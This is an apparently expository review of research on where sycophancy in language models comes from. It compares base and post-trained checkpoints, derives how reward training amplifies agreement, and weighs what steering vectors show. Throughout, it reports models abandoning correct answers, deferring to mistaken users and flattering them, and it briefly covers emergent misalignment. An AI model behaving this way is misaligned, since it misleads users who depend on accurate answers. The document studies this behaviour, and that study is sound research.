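All four base models shifted towards an answer that someone asserted in the prompt. Ranking the speakers by how far they moved the model gave much the same order for the base models as for their descendants. Yao and colleagues picked ten comparisons, such as whether a professor moves the model more than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The direction was the same for the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. However, the comparisons were mostly between suggestions with clearly different effects, and post-training did change the order in the middle of the ranking.

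Much of the deference can be produced just by mentioning an answer. One of the 40 sentences says only that B is among the options, without claiming that it is correct, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's saying that the answer was B. In the base models, the unreliable stranger's claim raised the odds of B about as much as this bare mention. A claim from a professor or from the user raised the log-odds by about 1 more than the bare mention did, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

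A base model's deference seems to be a good deal of priming and a modest amount of trust. In three of the four families, post-training raised the extra credit given to a professor or the user to between 2 and 4, while the Llama models stayed close to their base model's level. Post-training also taught the models to discount a source described as unreliable, which none of the base models did much.

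One could reasonably object that this isn't sycophancy. A base model predicts text, and if a professor has just said that the answer is B, the text that follows probably says B too. The model also gives weight to people other than the user, whom it has no reason to please. When Yao and colleagues tested larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, the weight shifted from the user towards the professor in both base models and assistants, which looks more like weighing testimony than pandering.

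On the other hand, the models had the right answer until someone suggested a wrong one, and a user who insisted on the wrong answer swayed them more than a professor who only stated it. Labelling the speakers as user and assistant reversed this preference in OLMo 2's base model, which then gave the professor more weight. Deferring to a claim fits the usual definition of sycophancy when it makes answers less accurate, but in a base model it may have nothing to do with pleasing the person who is asking.

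### Capitulation mostly comes later

In a second experiment, the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This objection gives no reason and names no alternative. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions that each model had answered correctly into five equal groups by how firmly it held the answer. They could measure only three of the base models, because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter.

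On MMLU, the Llama and Mistral base models dropped at most 20% of their right answers at every level of certainty. The Qwen2.5 base model dropped more at the two lowest levels, but all three dropped almost none of the answers they were most certain of. The released assistants dropped more than half of their least certain answers, with Llama 3.1's dropping nearly all of them, and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. Every post-trained checkpoint gave in more than its base model at each level of certainty. The base models also largely kept their answers on the other question sets, except one with only two options.

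In Tülu 3, the checkpoint straight after supervised fine-tuning capitulated most often, and preference optimization then reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage.

Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched to B on between 61% and 100% of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence came before the question, they switched on 12% to 52%. In most of them, greater certainty no longer did much to prevent switching. Every OLMo 2 checkpoint after the base abandoned all of the answers it had been most certain of, and the Mistral and Llama assistants abandoned nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than a response to evidence, because a model weighing evidence should switch less often when it is more certain.

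The exception was Qwen2.5's assistant, which switched on only about a quarter of its most confident answers, less often than its base model did. Among the base models, Mistral's never switched on its most confident answers, but Llama 3.1's switched about half the time regardless of its confidence. The conclusion that post-training installs capitulation is therefore much better supported for objections that propose no answer than for those that do.

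Even under a bare objection, the base models' steadiness may have another explanation. Base models tend to repeat patterns in the text in front of them, so one that has just written "B" may write "B" again without treating the objection as a reason to reconsider. Post-training would then have taught the model that an objection is a reason to reconsider, and also taught it to respond badly. Genadi and colleagues, whose work on attention heads used models of a similar kind, got a quite different result. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, the base models in Genadi and colleagues' work, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters, abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. Model size or how the researchers posed the challenge might explain the difference, but nobody has checked.

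Yao and colleagues took every measurement from a single answer letter, after at most two turns of conversation. Models that reason before answering might behave differently, as might these models when giving advice in ordinary prose.

### Scores at each stage of training

Yang and colleagues cover some of that ground. They followed three families with published intermediate checkpoints, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through three very different tests:

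- SycEval asks questions about maths and medicine and then argues for a wrong answer. The score is the share of these arguments that turn a right answer into a wrong one.
- The opinion test uses Perez and colleagues' questions, and the score is how often the model sides with the user. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice. A judge model checks whether the reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the situation.

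The scores in the table are percentages. The final OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models also went through reinforcement learning on checkable problems after the preference stage.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
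| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The preference stage increased sycophancy in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also report that, after supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the score they would have after the preference stage. They conclude that the preference stage is not the main cause.

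The 92% figure is a little high because it measures from zero even on the opinion test, where a model that ignored the user would score 50. Measured from 50, the OLMo 3 checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning had only 68% of the final model's excess agreement. More than half of OLMo 3's increase from base to final came in the last stage, which was meant to reward correct answers. By the same measure, the base model in all three families already had about half of the final excess.

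The three tests also give conflicting results for the base models, which are the most sycophantic checkpoints in the table on SycEval and the least sycophantic on the other two. This is partly because SycEval's total combines subjects in which sycophancy changed in opposite directions. Between the base and the final Tülu 3 model, the rate fell from 54.6% to 24.6% on maths but rose from 61.2% to 71.9% on medicine, and SmolLM3 shows the same pattern. A model that has become better at maths can recalculate the answer when someone disputes it, but a disputed medical fact is much harder to check.

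ELEPHANT also combines behaviours that emerge at different stages of training. In coherent replies to its open-ended advice questions, the base models accepted the user's framing more than 90% of the time, about as often as the final models or more often. People who answered the same questions accepted it 63% of the time. Emotional validation rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in every model family. Models therefore seem to learn to accept questionable premises during pretraining and to develop a reassuring manner mostly afterwards.

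### When a base model's score means little

These figures for coherent replies leave out most of what the base models wrote. Many replies were malformed, with repetition or invented follow-up questions, and only 15% to 48% passed a check for coherence and relevance. The base models validated the user's feelings in 37% to 47% of coherent replies but in 22% to 30% of all replies, which is not far above the 19% for people. Neither range is quite right, because the full set includes replies too garbled to comfort anyone, and the coherent replies are probably not typical of what the models would write if they could always stay on topic.

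One part of ELEPHANT shows how a base model's sycophancy score can mislead. Models read accounts of personal conflicts and gave a one-word verdict on whether the writer was at fault. In one set of accounts, an online community had judged every writer to be at fault. OLMo 3's base model cleared 99.7% of these writers and SmolLM3's cleared 0.2%, but each model was giving nearly the same verdict to everyone, whatever the story. Yang and colleagues recognize this and don't treat the scores as judgements. A reader who did could conclude from OLMo 3 that sycophancy begins in pretraining, or from SmolLM3 that it doesn't.

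### Sycophancy from someone else's assistant

Human preferences may contribute to sycophancy even when it appears during supervised fine-tuning. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, frontier models wrote a sizeable portion of the data for that stage, and those models had already been through preference training. If annotators' tastes made an older assistant flattering, a new model could learn flattery by copying that assistant, without being trained on preference ratings. The new model's developer would correctly trace the behaviour to supervised fine-tuning, but the annotators would still be partly responsible.

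The same thing may be happening during pretraining. Recent pretraining data presumably includes a lot of text that chatbots wrote, so a behaviour already present in a base model may not have been learnt from people. That might help explain why three recent, fairly small base models agreed with users about 72% of the time when OpenAI's older ones barely did, though differences in the prompts could also be responsible.

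When Yang and colleagues scored the training data with their sycophancy vector, pretraining text scored lowest. Supervised and preference data had fairly similar averages, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were supervised.

It is unclear how much of this is about sycophancy. The top dataset for both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consists of maths problems about named characters. In a typical example, a farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cows, and the reply sets out the calculation. The researchers notice that high-scoring data tends to contain named people and cheerful words, so the vector may partly detect friendly prose. The replies that annotators or judges preferred also scored higher than the rejected ones in every family. By this measure, preference training favours sycophancy,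 even if it uses less data.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

The two studies' results agree more on the main question than their conclusions suggest. Both find that base models already side with a claim or opinion in the prompt, and neither finds that sycophancy begins at the preference stage. Both also find that preference optimization made Tülu 3 less sycophantic, and that sycophancy in the OLMo family rose from supervised fine-tuning to the final model, although they tested different OLMo generations.

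Two studies appear to conflict on how models respond when a user disputes an answer. Yao and colleagues report that base models largely hold firm and that post-training makes them give in. In Yang and colleagues' table, base models give in more than post-trained ones. Both studies tested the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so differences between the models tested can't fully explain the conflict.

The wording of the objections probably explains much of the difference. Every SycEval rebuttal names a wrong answer, and half of them add invented reasons or an invented citation. Yao and colleagues base their claim about base models on an objection that names no alternative answer and gives no reasons or citation. When they did name an alternative, the Llama base model switched about half the time, not far from its 59% on SycEval.

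Half of the SycEval rebuttals come before the question, as a note that gives the supposed answer. A model that gives in to one of these is deferring to a claim in the prompt. Yao and colleagues found this deference in every base model, but the SycEval total counts it together with capitulation.

The prompt format also matters. Yang and colleagues gave base models a plain transcript that ended with "Revised Answer:" after the user's objection. A text predictor is likely to continue with a different answer, since people rarely write "revised answer" before repeating their original one. The post-trained models got an ordinary chat message without that label. This difference would make the base models look more sycophantic, whereas in the other study a tendency to repeat themselves might have made them look less sycophantic.

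Finally, SycEval counts changed answers. Post-training makes models hold their answers more firmly, so the count can fall even if the models weigh the user's claim as heavily as before. The fall from base to final model on SycEval therefore isn't good evidence that post-training made the models less deferential. Gupta and colleagues and Blank and colleagues use similar counts to place the origin of sycophancy in post-training, so the same caution applies to their conclusions.

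An easy test of most of this explanation would be to give the Llama base model the bare objection with and without the "Revised Answer:" label, then do the same with an objection that names an alternative. If the label alone made the model drop its answers, the two studies would be consistent, but if it made no difference, something else must explain the gap.

This distinction already affects what we can infer from steering. The usual sycophancy vector comes from questions in which the user reveals a view before the model answers for the first time. The evidence of a pretraining origin is strongest for this form of sycophancy. It is therefore the form least likely to be a superficial addition from post-training, even if subtracting the vector from an assistant makes the agreement disappear.

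## What post-training adds, and whether the steering direction is older

Steering a finished assistant cannot show when it became sycophantic, because the result depends only on the final weights. Suppose two developers arrive at exactly the same weights, one by pretraining on a lot of flattery and the other by rewarding flattery afterwards. Every steering experiment would give the same result on both models.

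Some developers publish checkpoints from earlier in training, so researchers can estimate when sycophancy and the steering direction appeared. They can measure how sycophantic each checkpoint is without steering, as Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did. They can also compute a vector from each checkpoint and steer that checkpoint with it, or use an early checkpoint's vector to steer the finished assistant. These experiments may give different dates, since a model could have a usable direction long before it becomes sycophantic.

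### A flatterer called Alex

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran both kinds of steering experiment on OLMo-3-7B, using 17 checkpoints from pretraining. A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to be sycophantic, so they gave it text to continue. The text describes a man called Alex, who either has "an almost pathological compulsion to please those around him" or prides himself on his honesty. It then gives him a situation to respond to, such as a friend asking whether a business idea is brilliant. They computed a persona vector from the two kinds of continuation in the usual way.

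A usable vector existed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. It may have formed earlier, but the method can't find one until the model can write coherently. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, though later ones generally had a larger effect. The results were broadly similar in Apertus-8B, whose earliest published checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

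The direction changed a good deal over that time. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero, so the early and late vectors are clearly related but far from identical. Successful steering also doesn't prove that the assistant still uses the early direction, because quite different vectors can suppress or increase the same behaviour.

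Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training brings out personas that pretraining has already formed. This is well supported if it means that the model can portray a flatterer. But their vector for an evil version of Alex also formed early and steered the finished assistant, and few people would infer that pretraining had made the assistant habitually malicious. An early direction shows that the model can represent a kind of character, but not how often it behaves like that character when nobody steers it.

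### Weaker signals in base models

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, derived a direction from behaviour instead. They gave five assistants multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark ("I've grown to believe that C is the answer"), irrelevant facts, wrongly answered examples or a fake earlier answer. For the questions that a model got right without the cue, they computed the direction between prompts where it then followed the cue and prompts where it kept its correct answer. Subtracting this direction from the finished assistants corrected 7–20% of the errors that the cues had caused, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

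They then gave the same prompts to the five base models and counted how often each one gave in.

| Model | Base: times it gave in | Assistant: times it gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Four of the base models almost never gave in. Both versions of each model got identical prompts, so the prompts were probably in a chat format, which base models handle less well. That might account for some of the difference. In the Qwen report that Gupta and colleagues cite, Alibaba says it used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which might explain why Qwen's base model was the exception.

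Most of the base models gave in too rarely for Gupta and colleagues to compute a direction from the models' own behaviour. The researchers instead sorted the prompts by whether the *assistant* had given in, and tested whether the base model's activations could distinguish the two groups. Because some questions are harder than others, they repeated the test with the cues removed and treated the difference between the two scores as the signal specific to the cue.

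When the cue was a user's suggested answer, the base models' AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.70 with the suggestion and 0.54 without it. For five other kinds of cue, the average difference was only 0.03. The base models' directions also had little in common with the assistants'; their average cosine similarity was 0.04 to 0.10 in the four families other than Qwen. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction is "not literally absent from base models", but that post-training amplifies it three- to fivefold and reorients it.

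The three- to fivefold figure comes from comparing scores with different baselines. For the base models, Gupta and colleagues subtract the score on prompts without the cue, while for the assistants they subtract only the score of a random direction. When the cue is a suggested answer, the score is 0.20 above chance in the base models and 0.33 above chance in the assistants, which is a much smaller increase. AUROC is also a poor measure of how strongly the model responds to a cue.

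The borrowed labels create a bigger problem. If a base model gives in often, but on different questions from the assistant, the test will find almost nothing. This seems to have happened with Qwen, whose base model gave in more than its assistant did, yet the signal specific to the cues was slightly negative. So the test is better at showing whether the base model already had the assistant's particular pattern of giving in than whether it was sycophantic.

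### Do the two experiments measure the same thing?

They don't, and their results are compatible.

| | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A description of Alex and a situation | A question with a misleading cue |
| Comparison | Alex the flatterer and Alex the honest man | Prompts where the assistant gave in and prompts where it held firm |
| What a base model needs for a strong result | The ability to write about a flatterer | Activations that predict when the assistant will give in |
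| Result in base models | A usable direction almost from the start | A weak signal, clearest for a user's suggested answer |

A model can learn from novels how a flatterer talks without becoming more likely to accept a wrong answer in a quiz. It can also accept a wrong answer because someone has just mentioned it, without representing anyone as a flatterer.

Researchers could fairly easily test how closely the two are related by computing the Alex vector from OLMo-2's base model, then checking whether it predicts when the assistant gives in to a suggestion and whether subtracting it restores the right answers. If it did both, the assistant would probably be using something the model learned in pretraining for describing flatterers. If it did neither, the early vector would mostly be evidence about storytelling.

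### How much a model yields, and on which questions

The largest study of checkpoints so far helps explain the weak signal in base models. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models and their training histories. Each item is a short moral account. In one, the narrator bakes a friend cookies with peanuts instead of chocolate chips, because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. Huang and Cai write the model's first verdict themselves, making it "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another, so every checkpoint starts from the same verdict in each run. The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict or makes a neutral remark.

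The neutral remark is an important control because models can change a verdict without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B had a 46% probability of changing its verdict after a neutral remark. Huang and Cai measure capitulation as how much more probable a change is when the user disagrees than after a neutral remark.

Capitulation appeared at different times in different models. In OLMo-3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 before post-training, within 2,000 steps after the developers added data that included instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first published checkpoint. In Apertus, capitulation changed little until supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27. From the base model to the finished one, capitulation went up in some models and down in others, with a median change of 0.11. In most of these models, post-training adjusted the amount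 of sycophancy rather than creating it.

Post-training did determine *which* questions a model yields on. To show this, Huang and Cai tried to predict how much the finished model would yield on each item. They first used an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added how much that checkpoint yielded on each item, and calculated

I = 1 − (error with both) / (error with the unpressured answers alone)

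where the error is the sum of squared prediction errors on items left out of the fitting. If the unpressured answers leave an error of 100 and the checkpoint's pattern of yielding reduces it to 15, I is 0.85. This is the result for Tülu-3 8B when the earlier checkpoint comes from its own preference stage. Another assistant trained from the same base model reaches only 0.19. Across 29 models, the median for the base model is 0.03.

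For example, Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant are both built on Llama 3.1 8B. When the user disagrees about the peanut cookies, the probability that Hermes-3 changes its verdict rises from 0.12 to 0.94, while the probability for Meta's assistant rises only from 0.49 to 0.60.

If post-training determines which questions the assistant gives in on, a base model's activations should predict little about when the assistant will give in, even if the base model is already quite sycophantic. The weak signal Gupta and colleagues found in those activations is therefore poor evidence that sycophancy began in post-training. Their counts of how often base models gave in are better evidence.

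The base models' patterns were too unstable for post-training to preserve much of them anyway. Across the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 pretraining runs, the patterns of even neighbouring checkpoints had little in common beyond the verdicts they changed without pressure. But the base models' activations contained some information about the finished model's pattern that their answers did not. Adding the activations improved I by 0.07 for the two OLMo-3 7B assistants and by 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32B ones, though activations from unrelated models also helped a little.

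For five versions of OLMo-3 7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the base model's pattern predicted the final pattern much better, with I between 0.33 and 0.94. The supervised and preference stages therefore seem to do more than reinforcement learning to determine where a model yields.

Huang and Cai also rewrote the conversations as stories about a third person. Every post-trained checkpoint they compared yielded less in the stories, and the rewriting also changed which items the models yielded on. In the OLMo-3 7B models, the correlation between the item patterns in stories and in ordinary dialogue ranged from −0.30 to 0.47. This is another reason not to assume that a vector made from stories about a flatterer captures how the assistant behaves in conversation.

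### Old information, new use

Post-training might also leave a representation mostly unchanged while changing how the model uses it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found this for two judgements unrelated to sycophancy: whether a statement containing "not" is true, and whether a person or an AI wrote a German text.

He compared linear probes on the activations with the models' own answers, and scored both by d′, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between the scores for true and false statements. It is zero at chance and negative if false statements tend to be ranked above true ones. On statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes on the base models of both OLMo 2 and Apertus were perfect, reaching the maximum d′ of 4.54. The base models' answers scored only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning raised these scores to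 3.36 and 4.54. The information was already in the base models' activations, and training led the models to use it in their answers.

Post-training made answers about authorship worse, by an average of 0.34 across six model families. Laubrock then fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles. Including the judgements raised d′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on a separate set of newspaper texts, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on chat messages, where different features distinguish human writing from AI writing.

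Sycophancy could develop in the same way. A base model might represent both that the user believes the answer is C and that C is false, and post-training might then give the user's belief more influence over the answer. The behaviour would be new, even though the model already had the representation it relies on. A vector that blocks the representation of the user's belief would suppress the behaviour in the finished assistant, but this wouldn't show when the belief began to affect the answer.

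Post-training can change early parts of the network as well as the last step, even when it adds little new information. When Laubrock replaced the first 8 of the base Apertus model's 32 layers with those of the fine-tuned model, the combined model lost the base model's ability to judge authorship on a set of textbook summaries. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning also changed how the model represented the negated statement. Copying only the fine-tuned model's activations for that statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement.

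### How reward training amplifies a behaviour

Whatever the earlier stages leave behind, training on a reward can make it much more common. Developers usually reward the model for high-scoring replies and penalize it for moving away from the model they started with. They maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model is usually one that has already been through supervised fine-tuning.

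The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(reward / β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If every agreeing reply earns the same reward and every correcting reply earns another, the rescaling cancels out when we divide one probability by the other:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the reward for agreeing is 1 higher than the reward for correcting the user, and β is 0.5, the odds are multiplied by exp(1 / 0.5) = exp(2) ≈ 7.4. The new odds are about 1.85, so the model now agrees about 65% of the time.

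The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Agreement before | After, with β = 0.5 | After, with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% |
| 20% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% |

A behaviour with zero probability stays at zero, but language models give almost every sequence of words at least a tiny probability, so strictly speaking sycophancy is never absent from a base model. In practice, it can be effectively absent. If a model would flatter someone once in ten million replies, training may never sample that reply, so there is nothing to reward.

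*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* covers the general case, in which rewards vary within each group. (It uses β for the inverse of the quantity here.) The theorem states that, for a given prompt, the share of agreeing replies changes by

Cov(A, exp(reward / β)) / average of exp(reward / β)

where A is 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't, and both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's replies. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing replies have the higher average of exp(reward / β).

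Agreement can become more common even if its average reward is lower than correction's, so a developer who checks only the average rewards could miss the increase. Suppose every correction earns 1, while 90% of agreeing replies earn 0 and the other 10% are charming enough to earn 3. Agreement then earns 0.3 on average. But with β = 0.5, the average of exp(reward / β) is about 41 for agreement and 7.4 for correction, so agreement rises from 20% of replies to 58%. With a much stronger penalty, β = 5, it falls slightly, to 18%.

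To see how often real rewards favour agreement, the researchers took a set of questions containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The theory predicts this result, but it is unsurprising, since choosing replies by a reward that favours agreement should produce more agreement.

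The paper also derives the smallest correction that would stop the increase, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a mistaken user. In the 20% example, the penalty would be 1, equal to the reward advantage of agreeing. The model would still agree 20% of the time, because the correction prevents amplification but doesn't reduce the sycophancy that was already there.

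### Doubling at the preference stage

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a large increase in sycophancy in a real training pipeline. The researchers asked OLMo-3-7B 1,000 questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 different ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after direct preference optimization, which multiplies the odds of switching by about 3.5. Under the formula, this is equivalent to a reward difference of about 1.2β in favour of giving in, if every question behaved alike.

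The preferred replies in the training data were not more agreeable, which would have been the obvious explanation. A judge model labelled 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact.

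The cause seems to be which models wrote the replies. For about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies reduced it to 0.6%. Apparently the trained model learnt to be more like the model that wrote the preferred replies and less like the other, including in ways the training examples did not show. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible made little difference.

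This complicates the account in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which traces the problem to annotators who prefer agreement. The paper's amplification theorem still applies, because it holds regardless of why a reward favours agreement. Direct preference optimization has an implicit reward, which here was higher for replies more typical of the larger Qwen model, including giving in when a user challenges an answer.

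Preference training doesn't always have this effect, and here too it made the official Tülu-3 8B model slightly less sycophantic. When the researchers replaced its preference data with replies from the same two Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled. The effect evidently depends on the data, so the name of the training stage doesn't reliably predict it.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that preference optimization suppresses the sycophantic persona in OLMo-3. This seems to be the opposite of what the other researchers found, but the two results are compatible because Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how much more sycophantic a vector could make the model, while the others measured how often it gave in without one. A model can become harder to steer towards flattery and also more likely to back down when someone says it is wrong.

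### Between absent and present

"Absent from the pretrained model" and "present in it" are better thought of as the ends of a scale. In between, the behaviour is present but weak, and later training amplifies it. One way to place a behaviour on the scale is to compare its odds before and after post-training. Here are three invented models that all end up agreeing with mistaken users 65% of the time:

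| Agreement in the base model | Odds multiplied by | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | about 186,000 | Absent for practical purposes |
| 20% | 7.4 | Present but weak, then amplified |
| 65% | 1 | Already fully present |

Real cases fall at different points on this scale. Gupta and colleagues followed OLMo-2 through its training stages and found that it gave in to misleading cues 5.3% of the time as a base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The odds rose by a factor of about 24, so the behaviour was present but weak in the base model. Qwen2.5 is close to the other end of the scale, because its base model already gave in more often than its assistant. The multiplier describes the size of the change, whatever caused it. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, so the amplification formula can't explain OLMo-2's increase.

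If a developer could undo post-training's effect on agreement, the three invented models would go back to agreeing 0.001%, 20% and 65% of the time. A vector that cut agreement to 5% in all three would not reveal that difference.

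## Whether one kind of superficiality implies another

We need at least one more premise to conclude from a successful steering experiment that a behaviour is superficial, and each sense of "superficial" needs a different one. These premises all sound plausible, so we can easily rely on one without noticing. In each argument below, B is the behaviour.

### From steerable to localized

1. Subtracting a vector at one place in the network makes the model do B less often.
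2. If changing one place changes a behaviour, that place produces the behaviour.
3. So one place produces B.

There is some reason to believe Premise 2. If cutting one wire in a car silences the horn and cutting others doesn't, that wire is probably part of the horn's circuit. Steering experiments use random vectors as a similar control. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) added a "language" vector at layer 18 of the small model Qwen 3.5-2B, which raised the share of Chinese characters in its output from almost none to 99%. With a random vector of the same length, the share was only 3%.

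But this control shows only that the direction matters, not that the vector would have failed at other layers. Srivastav found that it often worked at other layers too. The best layers varied with the model, the pair of languages and which of the two the model was switched to. When he removed the language direction from early or middle layers of the same model, it still wrote about as much Chinese as before.

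The problem is even clearer when facts are edited. The method that Hase and colleagues studied scored 99% at its default layer and above 96% at every other layer except the last. If an edit works at almost every layer, its success at one layer is almost no evidence of where the fact is stored.

### From steerable to cheap to reverse

1. Subtracting an 8-kilobyte vector makes the model do B less often.
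2. Making B less frequent while the vector is in place counts as reversing it.
3. So B is cheap to reverse.

This is the most defensible of the five arguments. A developer who only wants a product to stop doing B may not care how the rest of the network works.

However, premise 2 doesn't account for the vector's other effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two Gemma 2 models with 500 target concepts. Side effects on fluency, knowledge, safety and so on generally grew with the intended effect. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage overall.

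In Srivastav's experiments, Qwen reasoned in Chinese on 98% of 200 easy science questions under moderate steering, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 80.5%. Under strong steering, it wrote Chinese every time but never gave a valid answer. A vector therefore counts as reversing a behaviour only if a test also shows that it preserves what should stay the same. Buchan's vector might not pass such a test.

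Training may have added a lot even when a vector passes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a pretrained model could need a program of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach its best scores, and that post-training shortened this program by several orders of magnitude. A short addition to a finished assistant may be enough because post-training had already changed the model so much.

### From steerable to not goal-directed

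1. Subtracting a fixed vector makes the model do B less often.
2. If the model did B to bring about some outcome, it would find another way to bring it about.
3. So the model does not do B to bring about an outcome.

Premise 2 draws on the sensible idea that something with a goal tries another way to reach it when the usual way is blocked. A commuter whose usual road is closed takes another, while a toy train stops at the obstacle. A model that only does less of B under steering looks more like the train.

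But a commuter who hears that the office is closed also stops, and so does one whose car won't start. A vector might similarly change the model's prediction of what will happen, or block its output after it has selected a goal. This is why the two imaginary assistants responded identically to steering, and the maze agent could stop pursuing the cheese while still heading for another target.

An experiment that measures only B also can't detect a behaviour that replaces it. A better experiment would suppress agreement and check whether the model pleases the user in other ways, such as by praising them more. If praise increased, that would be some evidence of a goal, provided the vector didn't increase praise directly. If praise didn't increase, the model might have no goal, or the vector might have disabled the process that pursues it.

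### From steerable to narrow

1. Subtracting one fixed vector makes the model do B less often.
2. A behaviour that a fixed vector can control is simple, and simple habits stay close to the situations where the model learnt them.
3. So B is narrow.

The first half of premise 2 is reasonable. A fixed vector can't encode a rule with conditions, such as deferring to doctors only about medicine, so one might expect any behaviour it controls to be fairly crude.

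Emergent misalignment, which spreads far beyond its training data, is a counterexample to the second half. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately trained misaligned models have similar directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts an experiment in which removing one direction at every layer reduced misaligned replies from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

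Simplicity may even help a behaviour spread, since a simple rule like "agree with the user" applies to every conversation, and limiting it to tax law would make it apply to few.

### From steerable to absent from the pretrained model

1. Subtracting a vector from the assistant makes it do B less often.
2. Subtracting the vector undoes what post-training did.
3. So post-training put B there.

If post-training had only added a vector to the activations, premise 2 could be literally true, since subtracting that vector would restore the base model. Real training is sometimes similar. One of the misaligned models got its misalignment from an adapter, a small set of added weights, that could add to the activations along only one direction.

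Premise 2 fails even there. The direction the adapter wrote had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the direction whose removal almost eliminated the misalignment. Deleting this second direction from the adapter's contribution alone reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. The more effective removal therefore seems to have blocked something that later layers computed from the adapter's contribution, rather than cancelling the contribution itself.

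A vector can also control something that the base model already had. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked models whether simple statements were true and computed the direction that separates true statements from false ones. They then used it to flip the verdicts of the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. On statements about cities, a direction from the base model achieved 90% of the largest possible change, and the assistant's own direction achieved 88%. The direction for refusal, however, changed considerably during post-training.

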